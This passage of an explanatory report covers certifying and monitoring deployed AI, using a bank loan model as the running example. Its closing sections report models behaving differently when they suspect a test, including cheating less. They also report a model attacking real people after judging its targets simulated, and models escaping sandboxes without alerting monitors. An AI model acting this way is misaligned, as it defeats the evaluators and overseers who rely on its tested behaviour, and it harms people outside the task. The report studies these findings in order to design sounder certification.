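Another method, which treats every shift as a recording fault, had an error of 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change. When both happened at once, reweighting had an error of 0.11 and the other method had an error of 0.36. Assuming that performance had not changed would have given an error of 0.06.

Leest and colleagues propose using the data pipeline's logs to find the fault, then reproducing it on old data with known answers before reweighting. This generally improved the estimates on real datasets, including loan defaults. But they introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that someone had already identified them, though identifying a fault may be the harder part of the job in a bank.

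A third approach trains a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use it in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately, as long as it usually scores bad cases above good ones. The monitor tracks the share of cases that score above a cut-off. In a test on US census data, the researchers trained models to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. A bank could therefore take an alarm seriously, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. The monitor also uses only inputs, so it would not detect the employer's cuts.

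### Checking every day without false alarms

If the bank runs a test at the 5% level every day on that day's applications, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. False alarms also accumulate if the bank keeps retesting all the data collected so far. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a conventional test at the 10% level, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10% and kept growing.

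The bank could divide its 5% among all future checks, giving later checks smaller and smaller shares. Under one such scheme, the twelfth check would have to be significant at about the 0.02% level. Dividing the 5% this way loses a lot of statistical power, because consecutive checks share most of their data and the correction doesn't account for the overlap.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate a lower limit on the model's current error that is valid at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however often the error is checked.

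Some of these limits come from an argument about betting. The bank requires that wrong approvals make up at most 2% of applications. In a simple version of the argument, a monitor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the true rate is higher. Each wrong approval doubles its money, and every other application multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches €20. If the true rate is 2% or less, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 4%, the alarm comes after roughly 400 applications on average.

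The bank must check the model's prediction for every application at the same age, such as 12 months. Defaults become known before full repayments do, so counting outcomes as they arrive would make the model look worse than it is.

Many sequential monitors track the average error since launch, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If the loan model has an error of 8% for two years and then jumps to 14%, the average takes another year to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With a new test each month at the 5% level, false alarms would be at least 20 months apart on average. The expected delay before detection shrinks as the increase in error grows, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023).

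A few true answers can improve a monitor considerably. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model guess the missing answers and then correct for its mistakes:

estimated error = error by guessed answers + (true error − error by guessed answers, both on the labelled cases)

Suppose the loan model's estimated error, based on the guesses, is 6% on 1,000 recent applications. On 100 applications with known outcomes, the same method gives 5%, but the true error is 9%. The method was 4 percentage points too low on those 100, so the corrected estimate is 6% + 4%, or 10%. Bad guesses make this estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the applications with known outcomes are a random sample of current ones.

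In Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, one labelled and 15 unlabelled images arrived at each step, and the images gradually became noisier. The true error passed the limit at step 600. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised the alarm at about step 800. The combined method, which also used guesses for the unlabelled images, raised it at about step 760, a fairly modest gain. A monitor without any labels never raised it during the experiment. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms would have come later if that chance had been set lower.

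### Applicants the bank refused

For loans, the labelled cases are not a random sample because only approved applicants have outcomes, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, tried to check its model on 264 refused applicants. The model also rated them as risky, and the study took this as evidence that the model works for refused applicants too. But nobody knows whether these businesses would have repaid. The result shows that the model's ratings match the earlier refusals, and both could be wrong about the same applicants.

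Lenders can also infer the missing outcomes, a technique called reject inference. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) cites a 2020 reject inference method that aims to reduce the bias. Inferred outcomes depend on assumptions about how refused applicants compare with approved ones, so they can't replace the control sample in the monitoring plan.

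Without such a sample, retraining creates the feedback loop described earlier. If the model wrongly refuses most self-employed designers, for example, the bank gets almost no repayment records that could correct the mistake.

Decisions also change how people behave. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of lending in Kenya, a data scientist at a large bank describes customers who learned that using their account often would raise their credit limit. Frequent use then became a poorer sign of reliability. The bank responded by capping its effect and basing 85% of the final score on credit bureau data. Monitoring the inputs would have shown the extra account activity, but the bank could easily have taken it as a sign that customers had become more reliable.

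### Monitoring fairness

The bank can compare approval rates between groups every month. Equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants, is much harder to monitor because the bank only learns whether applicants were creditworthy if it approved them. If the bank uses only repayment records, this rate is 100% for every group. The model could start refusing twice as many creditworthy women without changing those figures.

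A bank can estimate how often its model refuses creditworthy applicants by lending to a small control sample of the people it would refuse. Suppose women and men each send 500 applications a month, and the model refuses 70 from each group, half of whom would have repaid. Each month the bank lends to five of the refused women and five of the refused men, chosen at random. After a year the sample contains 60 women, and the share who repay will be about 50%, give or take 13 points. Because most creditworthy women get a loan in the normal way, this is enough to estimate the approval rate for creditworthy women at 92%, give or take 2 points. The bank can then estimate the gap between creditworthy women's and men's approval rates to within about 2.5 points, which is enough to detect a gap of five points but not always one of three. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the sample would contain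 only two or three people a year.

Often the bank doesn't know who belongs to which group. Say there are two ethnic groups of equal size, 80% of each state their origin, and the bank approves 80% of those people in both groups. The measured gap is zero, but approval rates could still differ among the people who didn't answer. If the bank also approves 80% of them overall, the true gap between the groups could be as large as 8 points, which would happen if it approved everyone who didn't answer in one group and 60% in the other. The bank should therefore also track the approval rate of people who don't answer.

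Complaints may also come from a group that nobody anticipated, such as people who had taken parental leave. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists what data to log for such cases as an open question. For the loan model, a reasonable minimum is the full application, the score, the decision and the model version, so that an auditor can later pick out the group and recalculate. Data protection law limits how long the bank may keep these records.

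Shen and colleagues also warn that monitoring many metrics produces more false alarms than engineers can handle. If the bank checked the 40 combinations of sex, age and ethnic origin every month at the 5% level, it could expect 24 false alarms a year. Running a sequential test for each combination, with the permitted risk of a false alarm divided among the tests, would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real gap.

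A system's decisions can change who applies, and this feedback can improve a fairness measure while the situation gets worse. If word spreads that the bank refuses self-employed women, those with weaker applications may stop applying, and the approval rate among the rest will rise. The gap in approval rates between groups then narrows, although the bank serves fewer women. To detect this, the bank should also count the applications it receives from each group.

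## When does an update need a new certificate, and how should it be tested?

When monitoring shows that the loan model has become less accurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent applications. Retraining changes the weights, which produces a different model from the one the certifier tested. As Schweighofer and colleagues point out, a statistical test supports a conclusion only about the exact parameters tested. The old result may still be a reasonable estimate of the new model's accuracy, but nobody has shown that this accuracy is above 90%.

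Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new data overwrites patterns learned from older data. Suppose 40% of the bank's applicants are now self-employed, and retraining raises the model's accuracy for them from 74% to 93% but lowers its accuracy for salaried applicants from 94% to 89%. Overall accuracy rises from 86% to 90.6%. But if the bank stops advertising to small businesses and the self-employed go back to 10% of applicants, the new model's overall accuracy will be 89.4%, compared with 92% for the old one. A tester who looked only at the overall score for current applicants would miss this, so the certifier should also test each group separately.

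Many makers of medical AI avoid needing a new certificate by not updating their models. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical models after release, notes that models are generally locked once a regulator has authorised them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* attributes this partly to the paperwork and cost of a new assessment. A locked model keeps its original test result even though its accuracy may be declining, so a rule that makes every update expensive can leave patients or borrowers with a worse model.

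### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for every update. Article 43(4) requires one after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. Under Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a change after release is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

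For the loan model, that means the provider repeats its own internal control. If a notified body certified the system, Annex VII of the Act lets that body decide whether a change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows how hard it is to tell which changes are substantial modifications. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then feeds it performance reviews, uses it to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or uses the system for all its job openings. The answer is also unclear if the vendor replaces the underlying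 language model with a newer one that changes the system's accuracy.

Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modifications, but it had not done so when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Until the guidelines appear, providers can draw on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Schnurr summarises its test as a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and requires new protective measures.

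The Blue Guide also says that a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This could reduce retesting of the loan model's logging or user interface, but not much of its performance, because retraining can change every weight and therefore any decision.

### Changes planned in advance

A provider can keep many updates from counting as substantial modifications by planning them. Article 43(4) explicitly excludes changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. It's debatable whether a model that engineers retrain once a month "continues to learn", but that shouldn't matter much, since Article 3(23) excludes foreseen changes to any system.

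*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A sentence such as "we will retrain the model when necessary" could exempt almost any update. A more useful plan for the loan model would specify that each update uses the same application fields, the same type of model and the most recent three years of loans. Adding data from applicants' bank accounts would then fall outside the plan. The plan would also set the tests each version must pass and require the previous version to be kept ready in case the new one fails in use.

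Even a planned update to one system can cause problems in others that haven't changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one model to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and other models use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The risk model's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score can now mean a different level of risk than it did when the other models were tested, so they may perform worse. The same could happen to the loan model if a credit bureau changed how it calculates a score the model uses. The firm should ask its data suppliers to announce such changes, and retest the model when they do.

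### When the customer becomes the provider

The party that modifies a system may not have built it. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification that leaves it high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system.

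Suppose the bank has bought a model that the firm assessed for personal loans of up to €50,000, and starts using it for mortgages. The model was already high-risk, and mortgages fall under the same heading of Annex III. Schnurr finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one heading. But the Act defines the intended purpose by the uses and conditions in the provider's documents, which here exclude mortgages. The bank would therefore be unwise to assume it was still only a deployer.

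The original provider has to help the new one. The July 2026 amendment specified that this includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. Steptoe notes that the duty doesn't apply if the original provider expressly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. As worded, this exception is little use to the firm that sold the loan model, because that system was already high-risk.

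Schnurr finds no rule that directly requires the modifier to tell the original provider about the change. The firm could keep monitoring a model that the bank had altered months ago, so it would have reason to include a clause in the contract requiring the bank to report changes.

### Change plans for American medical devices

The FDA has the most developed system for handling planned changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers generally have to make another submission when they change a device after release. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022.

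The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release each update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

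The FDA issued its current final guidance in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Once it has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that this is not general permission for a device to learn on its own, acquire new uses or receive any replacement model the manufacturer chooses.

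*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, under its plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the disease whom it classifies correctly). The manufacturer kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. It also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients, which is a sensible guard against forgetting.

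Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone: 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies evidently counted devices differently.

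According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 72% of the plans in the larger study reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the FDA's three parts and a plan for notifying users. The researchers call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some manufacturers may not intend to update their devices. A likely barrier for those that do is that a plan covers only changes they can foresee when they apply, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* considers a serious limit for innovative devices. The same article reports that a proposed reform of medical device law would introduce such plans in the EU too.

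The FDA reviews a plan for updates before the manufacturer relies on it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a loan model writes its own plan, approves it as part of its self-assessment, and later decides whether an update stays within it. An independent certifier could add outside review by assessing the plan along with the first version of the model.

### Testing one version after another

The obvious way to check an update is to repeat the original tests on fresh applications. But each test gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the bank retrains every month and each version has a true accuracy of exactly 90%, so that none of them should pass. After 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false pass is

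1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but the bank would have to decide in advance how many updates to make. Schweighofer and colleagues instead recommend two methods that test versions in the order they appear.

Fixed-sequence testing evaluates each version at the full 5% significance level and stops at the first failure. An inadequate version can pass only if the first inadequate version in the series passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any number of updates, so the method seems ideal for a model that changes every month.

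Good versions sometimes fail too. With 500 test applications, a version that is 94% accurate has a 94% chance of passing, and the chance that 14 such versions all pass is about 42%. After a failure, the bank can't certify any later version in that series, however good it is. It could start a new series with a new 5% limit, but the original limit would not cover the two series combined.

The fallback procedure lets testing continue after a failure. The certifier divides the 5% among the planned updates in advance, using weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. If α is the total (here 5%) and αᵢ is the level for update i, then

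α₁ = α × w₁

αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + α × wᵢ if the previous update passed

αᵢ = α × wᵢ if it failed

An update that passes hands its level on to the next one, while an update that fails uses it up. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each update faces 1,000 fresh applications:

| Update | Own share of the 5% | Level used | Correct decisions needed | Correct decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
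| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 919 | 925 | Pass |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.5% + 1.5% = 4% | 917 | 911 | Fail |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 922 | 920 | Fail |

If the second update had passed, the third would have been tested at the full 5% level and needed only 916 correct decisions, so its 920 would have been enough. The second update's failure also lowers a good third version's chance of passing, from about 70% to 44% if its true accuracy is 92%.

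Handing on the significance level after a pass is safe for the same reason that fixed-sequence testing is. If the version that passed was adequate, its pass was not an error and used up none of the 5%. If it was inadequate, a false pass has already occurred, and further ones don't add to the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false pass. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a proof that both methods keep this rate within 5% whatever the mix of adequate and inadequate versions. Fixed-sequence testing is the fallback procedure with a weight of 1 for the first update and 0 for the rest.

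The weights should reflect the provider's plans. A provider that expects its third update to be major could save most of the 5% for it. But it must choose the weights before the first test, or it could give the largest share to whichever version happened to do well.

### Updates chosen after seeing the results

Both methods remain valid if the certifier reuses the same test applications, as long as the results don't influence the updates, but in practice they usually will. A firm that learns its model got 911 out of 1,000 right will change it and try again. If the firm keeps the changes that raise the score, it gradually fits the model to those 1,000 applications, even if it never sees them.

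Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger of reusing test data in *The reusable holdout*. They gave their simulated data random labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. An analyst who used the test data to help choose input fields still got a test accuracy of over 60%. They then put a program between the analyst and the test data. If a model scores about the same on the training and test data, the program reports only the training score. If the scores differ noticeably, it reports the test score with random noise added. The analyst therefore learned much less about the test data, and the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. However, the program can reveal only a limited number of such differences before it needs new test data.

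A certifier could tell the firm only "pass" or "fail" and keep the score secret. The firm would then have received one of two possible answers before the second update, so it could submit at most two different versions. There are at most four possible third versions, eight fourth ones and sixteen fifth ones, which makes at most 31 possible versions over five updates. The certifier can apply the Bonferroni correction to all 31 by testing each at about the 0.16% level. A version then needs 928 correct decisions out of 1,000 instead of 916. One that is 94% accurate would still pass about 95% of the time, but one that is 92% accurate would pass only 19% of the time. Reusing the data is therefore practical for a model well above its requirement, at least for a few updates.

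This correction assumes the worst about how the firm uses the answers. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed less wasteful corrections. Their methods pass on unused error allowance, much as the fallback procedure does, and allow for the tendency of successive model versions to make the same mistakes. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more beneficial updates than earlier methods did, while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

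Reusing test data has also done less harm in some public tests than it could in theory, as the second ImageNet test set showed. This is only limited reassurance for a certifier, because a firm whose sales depend on reaching one pass mark has a stronger incentive to exploit the results.

Fresh data are the safest for testing, but loan data arrive slowly. If outcomes take at least 12 months, a bank that retrains monthly will have released about 12 newer versions before it learns whether the first applicants assessed by a given version repaid their loans. The certifier can test on older applications that the bank kept out of training, but these may not reflect the latest change in applicants. The bank would probably do better to update once or twice a year and send applications affected by such changes to loan officers in the meantime.

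### An unlimited number of updates

Nobody knows how many updates a successful model will have. The fallback procedure can cover an unlimited number if the shares keep shrinking, for example by half each time. But the tenth update's own share is then only about 0.005%. If the ninth update failed, a tenth version that is 92% accurate would have only about a 3% chance of passing with 1,000 applications, while one that is 94% accurate would have about a 70% chance.

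Some of the policies in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) use "alpha-investing". Each test uses up part of an initial allowance for errors, and each update that passes restores some of it. A developer with a good record can therefore keep testing updates indefinitely.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Feng, Emerson and Simon limit how many bad updates the policy approves, or what proportion of approvals are bad, rather than the chance of approving even one bad update. That seems reasonable for a loan model, because a bad version does harm only until the bank replaces it. For a device whose first bad version could kill someone, limiting the chance of any bad approval is easier to defend.

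Their guarantees also assume that the population and the data source stay the same. A bank that retrains its model because its applicants have changed violates this assumption. It would at least have to test each version on current applicants and treat the error limit as approximate.

### Slow decline

A developer might compare each update only with the version before it. Proving that a new version is better takes a lot of data, so the usual requirement is that it is not worse by more than a small margin. If the margin is one percentage point, a model could fall from 94% to 89% over five updates, passing every comparison but ending below the bank's requirement. Drug researchers call this kind of decline "biocreep", and it can happen when each new medicine only has to be about as good as the last.

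In simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon, repeated updates regularly made a model less accurate over time when simple approval policies set no limit on wrongly approved updates. Policies that did set a limit kept this decline under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

A fixed minimum accuracy, such as 90%, blocks the worst updates, but it would still let a model that was 94% accurate when customers chose it decline almost to 90%. The certifier should therefore also compare each update with the version it originally certified. It should test both versions on the same fresh applications, because otherwise a recession, rather than the update, could cause a fall in accuracy.

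This comparison is fairly efficient because only the applications on which the versions disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 60 out of 1,000, and the new version is right about 38 of those and the original about 22. If the two were equally good, the new version would do at least this well only about 3% of the time, so this is good evidence that it's better. The certifier should repeat the comparison for important groups, since accuracy could fall for the self-employed even if overall accuracy stays steady.

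The AI Act's definition has a similar problem because the test is whether "a change" is substantial. Ten small updates might each have a negligible effect but together produce a very different model. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. Schnurr also argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules, but the argument is still a good one. A yearly comparison with the original version would take much less work than a full assessment of every update.

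### When a customer fine-tunes a certified model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. The bank might buy a certified loan model and fine-tune it on its own past borrowers. Schweighofer and colleagues leave open how to preserve certified qualities in such cases and who is legally responsible. Some properties clearly survive better than others:

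| Certified property | After fine-tuning | What the bank would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and fairness | The old results no longer apply | Test again on its own applicants |
| Proof that small changes can't alter a decision | The old proof no longer applies, though the method may | Run the proof again on the new weights |
| The model doesn't use a certain field | Survives if the field is still not an input | Confirm that the inputs are the same |
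| Detection of unfamiliar applications | Doubtful, especially if the detector uses the model's outputs | Set and test the alarm threshold again |
| Logging, and a loan officer's power to overrule the model | Usually survives | Check that the new version works with them |
| The firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Still valid, but doesn't cover the bank's work | Use its own procedures for fine-tuning |

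Part of the accuracy result can sometimes carry over. If the fine-tuned version makes the same decision as the certified one on all but 1% of applications, its accuracy can't be more than one percentage point lower. The bank can measure how often the two versions' decisions differ on recent applications without waiting to see who repays.

In the running example, fine-tuning could change at most about four decisions in every 1,000 before the bank lost its evidence that the model's accuracy exceeds 90%. This is because the original result of 920 correct decisions out of 1,000 shows with 95% confidence only that accuracy was above about 90.4%. The argument also holds only if the bank's applicants resemble those in the certified application domain, and banks usually fine-tune a model because their applicants differ.

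Legal responsibility depends largely on what the firm wrote in its initial assessment. If the firm foresaw fine-tuning, set limits on the data and specified the tests, the bank could fine-tune within that plan and the firm would probably remain the provider. If the firm did not foresee fine-tuning and the change affects compliance, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25. The bank then needs its own conformity assessment, technical documentation, quality management system and monitoring plan.

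Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment, which determines who bears the cost of later ones. A provider that wants to limit its responsibility can leave fine-tuning out of its plan while still selling the model as easy to adapt. A small bank may not notice the gap until a customer complains and the supervisor asks for documentation that neither company has written. The contract should therefore state whether the provider's plan covers fine-tuning, which tests the bank must run and who keeps the results. The certificate should identify the exact version it covers, for example with a digital fingerprint of the weights, so that nobody can present it as evidence about a model that the bank has since altered.

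## Can general-purpose models and agents be certified?

The bank's loan model does one job, but a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a contract, write software or discuss a divorce. Its developer doesn't know what customers will use it for. When used as an agent, it can also send emails or fill in forms.

Suppose the bank also wants a certificate for a loan adviser that it has built on a language model rented from a developer. Customers type questions in their own words. The adviser explains the bank's loans, suggests how much to borrow, and can complete an application and send it to the loan model.

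### No fixed domain, answer or version

A certifier who follows Schweighofer and colleagues needs random samples from a defined application domain. For the loan model, the bank can sample from its log of application forms. The adviser, however, has to deal with anything a customer might type. The bank could run a pilot and sample from the recorded conversations, but testers could reuse only the opening questions on a new version, because what a customer says next depends on the adviser's last answer.

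The underlying language model is even harder to certify, because there is no population of "all uses" to sample from. If the model answers 95% of questions about loans correctly and 70% of questions about tax, its overall score could be anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of questions, and nobody can say which mix is correct.

To certify an agent, the certifier has to test whole tasks, not just single answers. If the adviser takes 20 steps to complete an application and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only about 82% of applications without a mistake, assuming the errors are unrelated.

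Many of the questions customers ask the adviser also have no agreed correct answer. Testers can check whether it quoted the right interest rate. But if a customer asks whether to take out a €20,000 loan to pay off credit cards, two competent human advisers may disagree. If they agree on only 80% of such questions, either one would fail a test that required matching the other on 90%. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that evaluators often resort to comparisons, such as "no worse than baseline". The baseline is often a human or automated system that nobody has certified, so a good result shows only that the new system is no worse than something of unknown quality.

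Lee and colleagues point out that developers may update a rented model without notice, so the owner of a system built on it can't freeze the version that the certifier tested. The bank controls its own fine-tuning, but if the developer replaces the model, the advice may change even though the bank's instructions and documents stay the same.

The bank could negotiate for a fixed version, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It could also ask the adviser the same 200 questions every night. A change that affected 2% of such answers would have a 98% chance of altering at least one of the 200. But language models often word the same answer differently, so the bank would have to compare the content of the answers and expect some false alarms.

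### When a system suspects a test

Certification relies on a system behaving in use as it did during testing. The loan model gives the same answer to the same form whoever submits it, but a language model can detect signs of a test, such as an obviously invented customer, and may mention them in the reasoning it writes before answering.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

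This shows that testers can't assume such a model will treat their scenarios as real. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, changed its behaviour as a result, or would treat real customers worse. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model raised the same possibility in 96% of real conversations, raising it would not distinguish tests from ordinary use, and the test could still be a good guide to how the model behaves with real customers.

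Suppose the loan adviser recommends an unaffordable loan in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 6% of the rest. If it classifies 96% of test conversations and 10% of real ones as tests, the certifier will measure a rate of about 1.2%, while the rate for the bank's customers will be 5.5%. With a limit of 2%, a large enough test would pass the adviser with high confidence, because adding test conversations makes the estimate more precise without moving it closer to the rate customers face.

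It is less clear whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but giving it an objective for the test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the objective was right or wrong.

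A small experiment on a newer model found a change in the opposite direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because "measures agent behaviour" hints at the objective as well as revealing that the task is a test.

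*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For three earlier models the share was 32% to 36%. This measure is closer to what a certifier needs than AISI's 96%, since it concerns choices and not just thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a certifier can't correct the test result.

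Changing supplier may not avoid test awareness for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

A model can also be wrong about what is a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to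 think nothing is real. A certifier should therefore count the loan adviser's recommendation of an unaffordable loan as a failure, even if the adviser had noted that the customer was probably fictional.

The most direct check is to compare test results with results in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The certifier could grade 1,000 test conversations and, after a limited release, 1,000 real ones. If 12 of the test conversations and 30 of the real ones contained a bad recommendation, the certifier should withdraw the test result, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The drawback is that real customers have to use the adviser before the certifier can make this comparison. The comparison also provides little evidence about very rare failures.

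### Certifying one use

The bank can avoid some of these problems by seeking a certificate for the adviser rather than the language model. It could limit the adviser to personal loans for existing customers and have it refer all other questions to staff. The certifier would then test the adviser's answers to questions that have a right answer, such as those about rates, fees and monthly repayments, and separately test how reliably it recognises questions it should refer. The certificate would name the version of the language model, the bank's instructions, the documents the adviser can consult and the software it can use, because changing any of them could change the adviser's behaviour.

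Conventional software can enforce some of the requirements. To ensure that the adviser never submits an application without the customer's consent, the bank can deny it the ability to submit and have a separate program do so only after the customer presses a button. The certifier can inspect that program in the usual way, and the guarantee holds whatever the language model writes, even if it behaves differently when tested. The advice itself still needs testing, because a customer can press the button after being badly advised.

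A bank might instead give the adviser more freedom and have a second AI system monitor it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, reports that such monitoring is now common, but that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than anticipated. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the least protected sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

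That percentage leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the rate over all runs was about 16%. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring is therefore still useful, but a certifier should test the monitor with the current model rather than rely on results from an older one.

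### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. Lee and colleagues define a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

The bank's main claim might be that the adviser does not expose personal-loan customers to an unacceptable risk of debts they can't afford. It would break this down into smaller claims:

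| Claim | Evidence | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser states costs correctly | Test on sampled questions | The bank changes its loans or documents |
| It can't submit an application alone | Inspection of the submission program | The bank gives it new tools |
| It behaves with customers as it did in tests | Comparison of test and real conversations | The supplier changes the model |
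| The bank notices supplier changes | Nightly questions, contract terms | The nightly check misses a known change |

This improves on a single accuracy score because the bank has to write down the assumption about test behaviour, so critics can challenge it. Lee and colleagues also want developers to link claims to live measurements, so that they update the evidence as the system changes.

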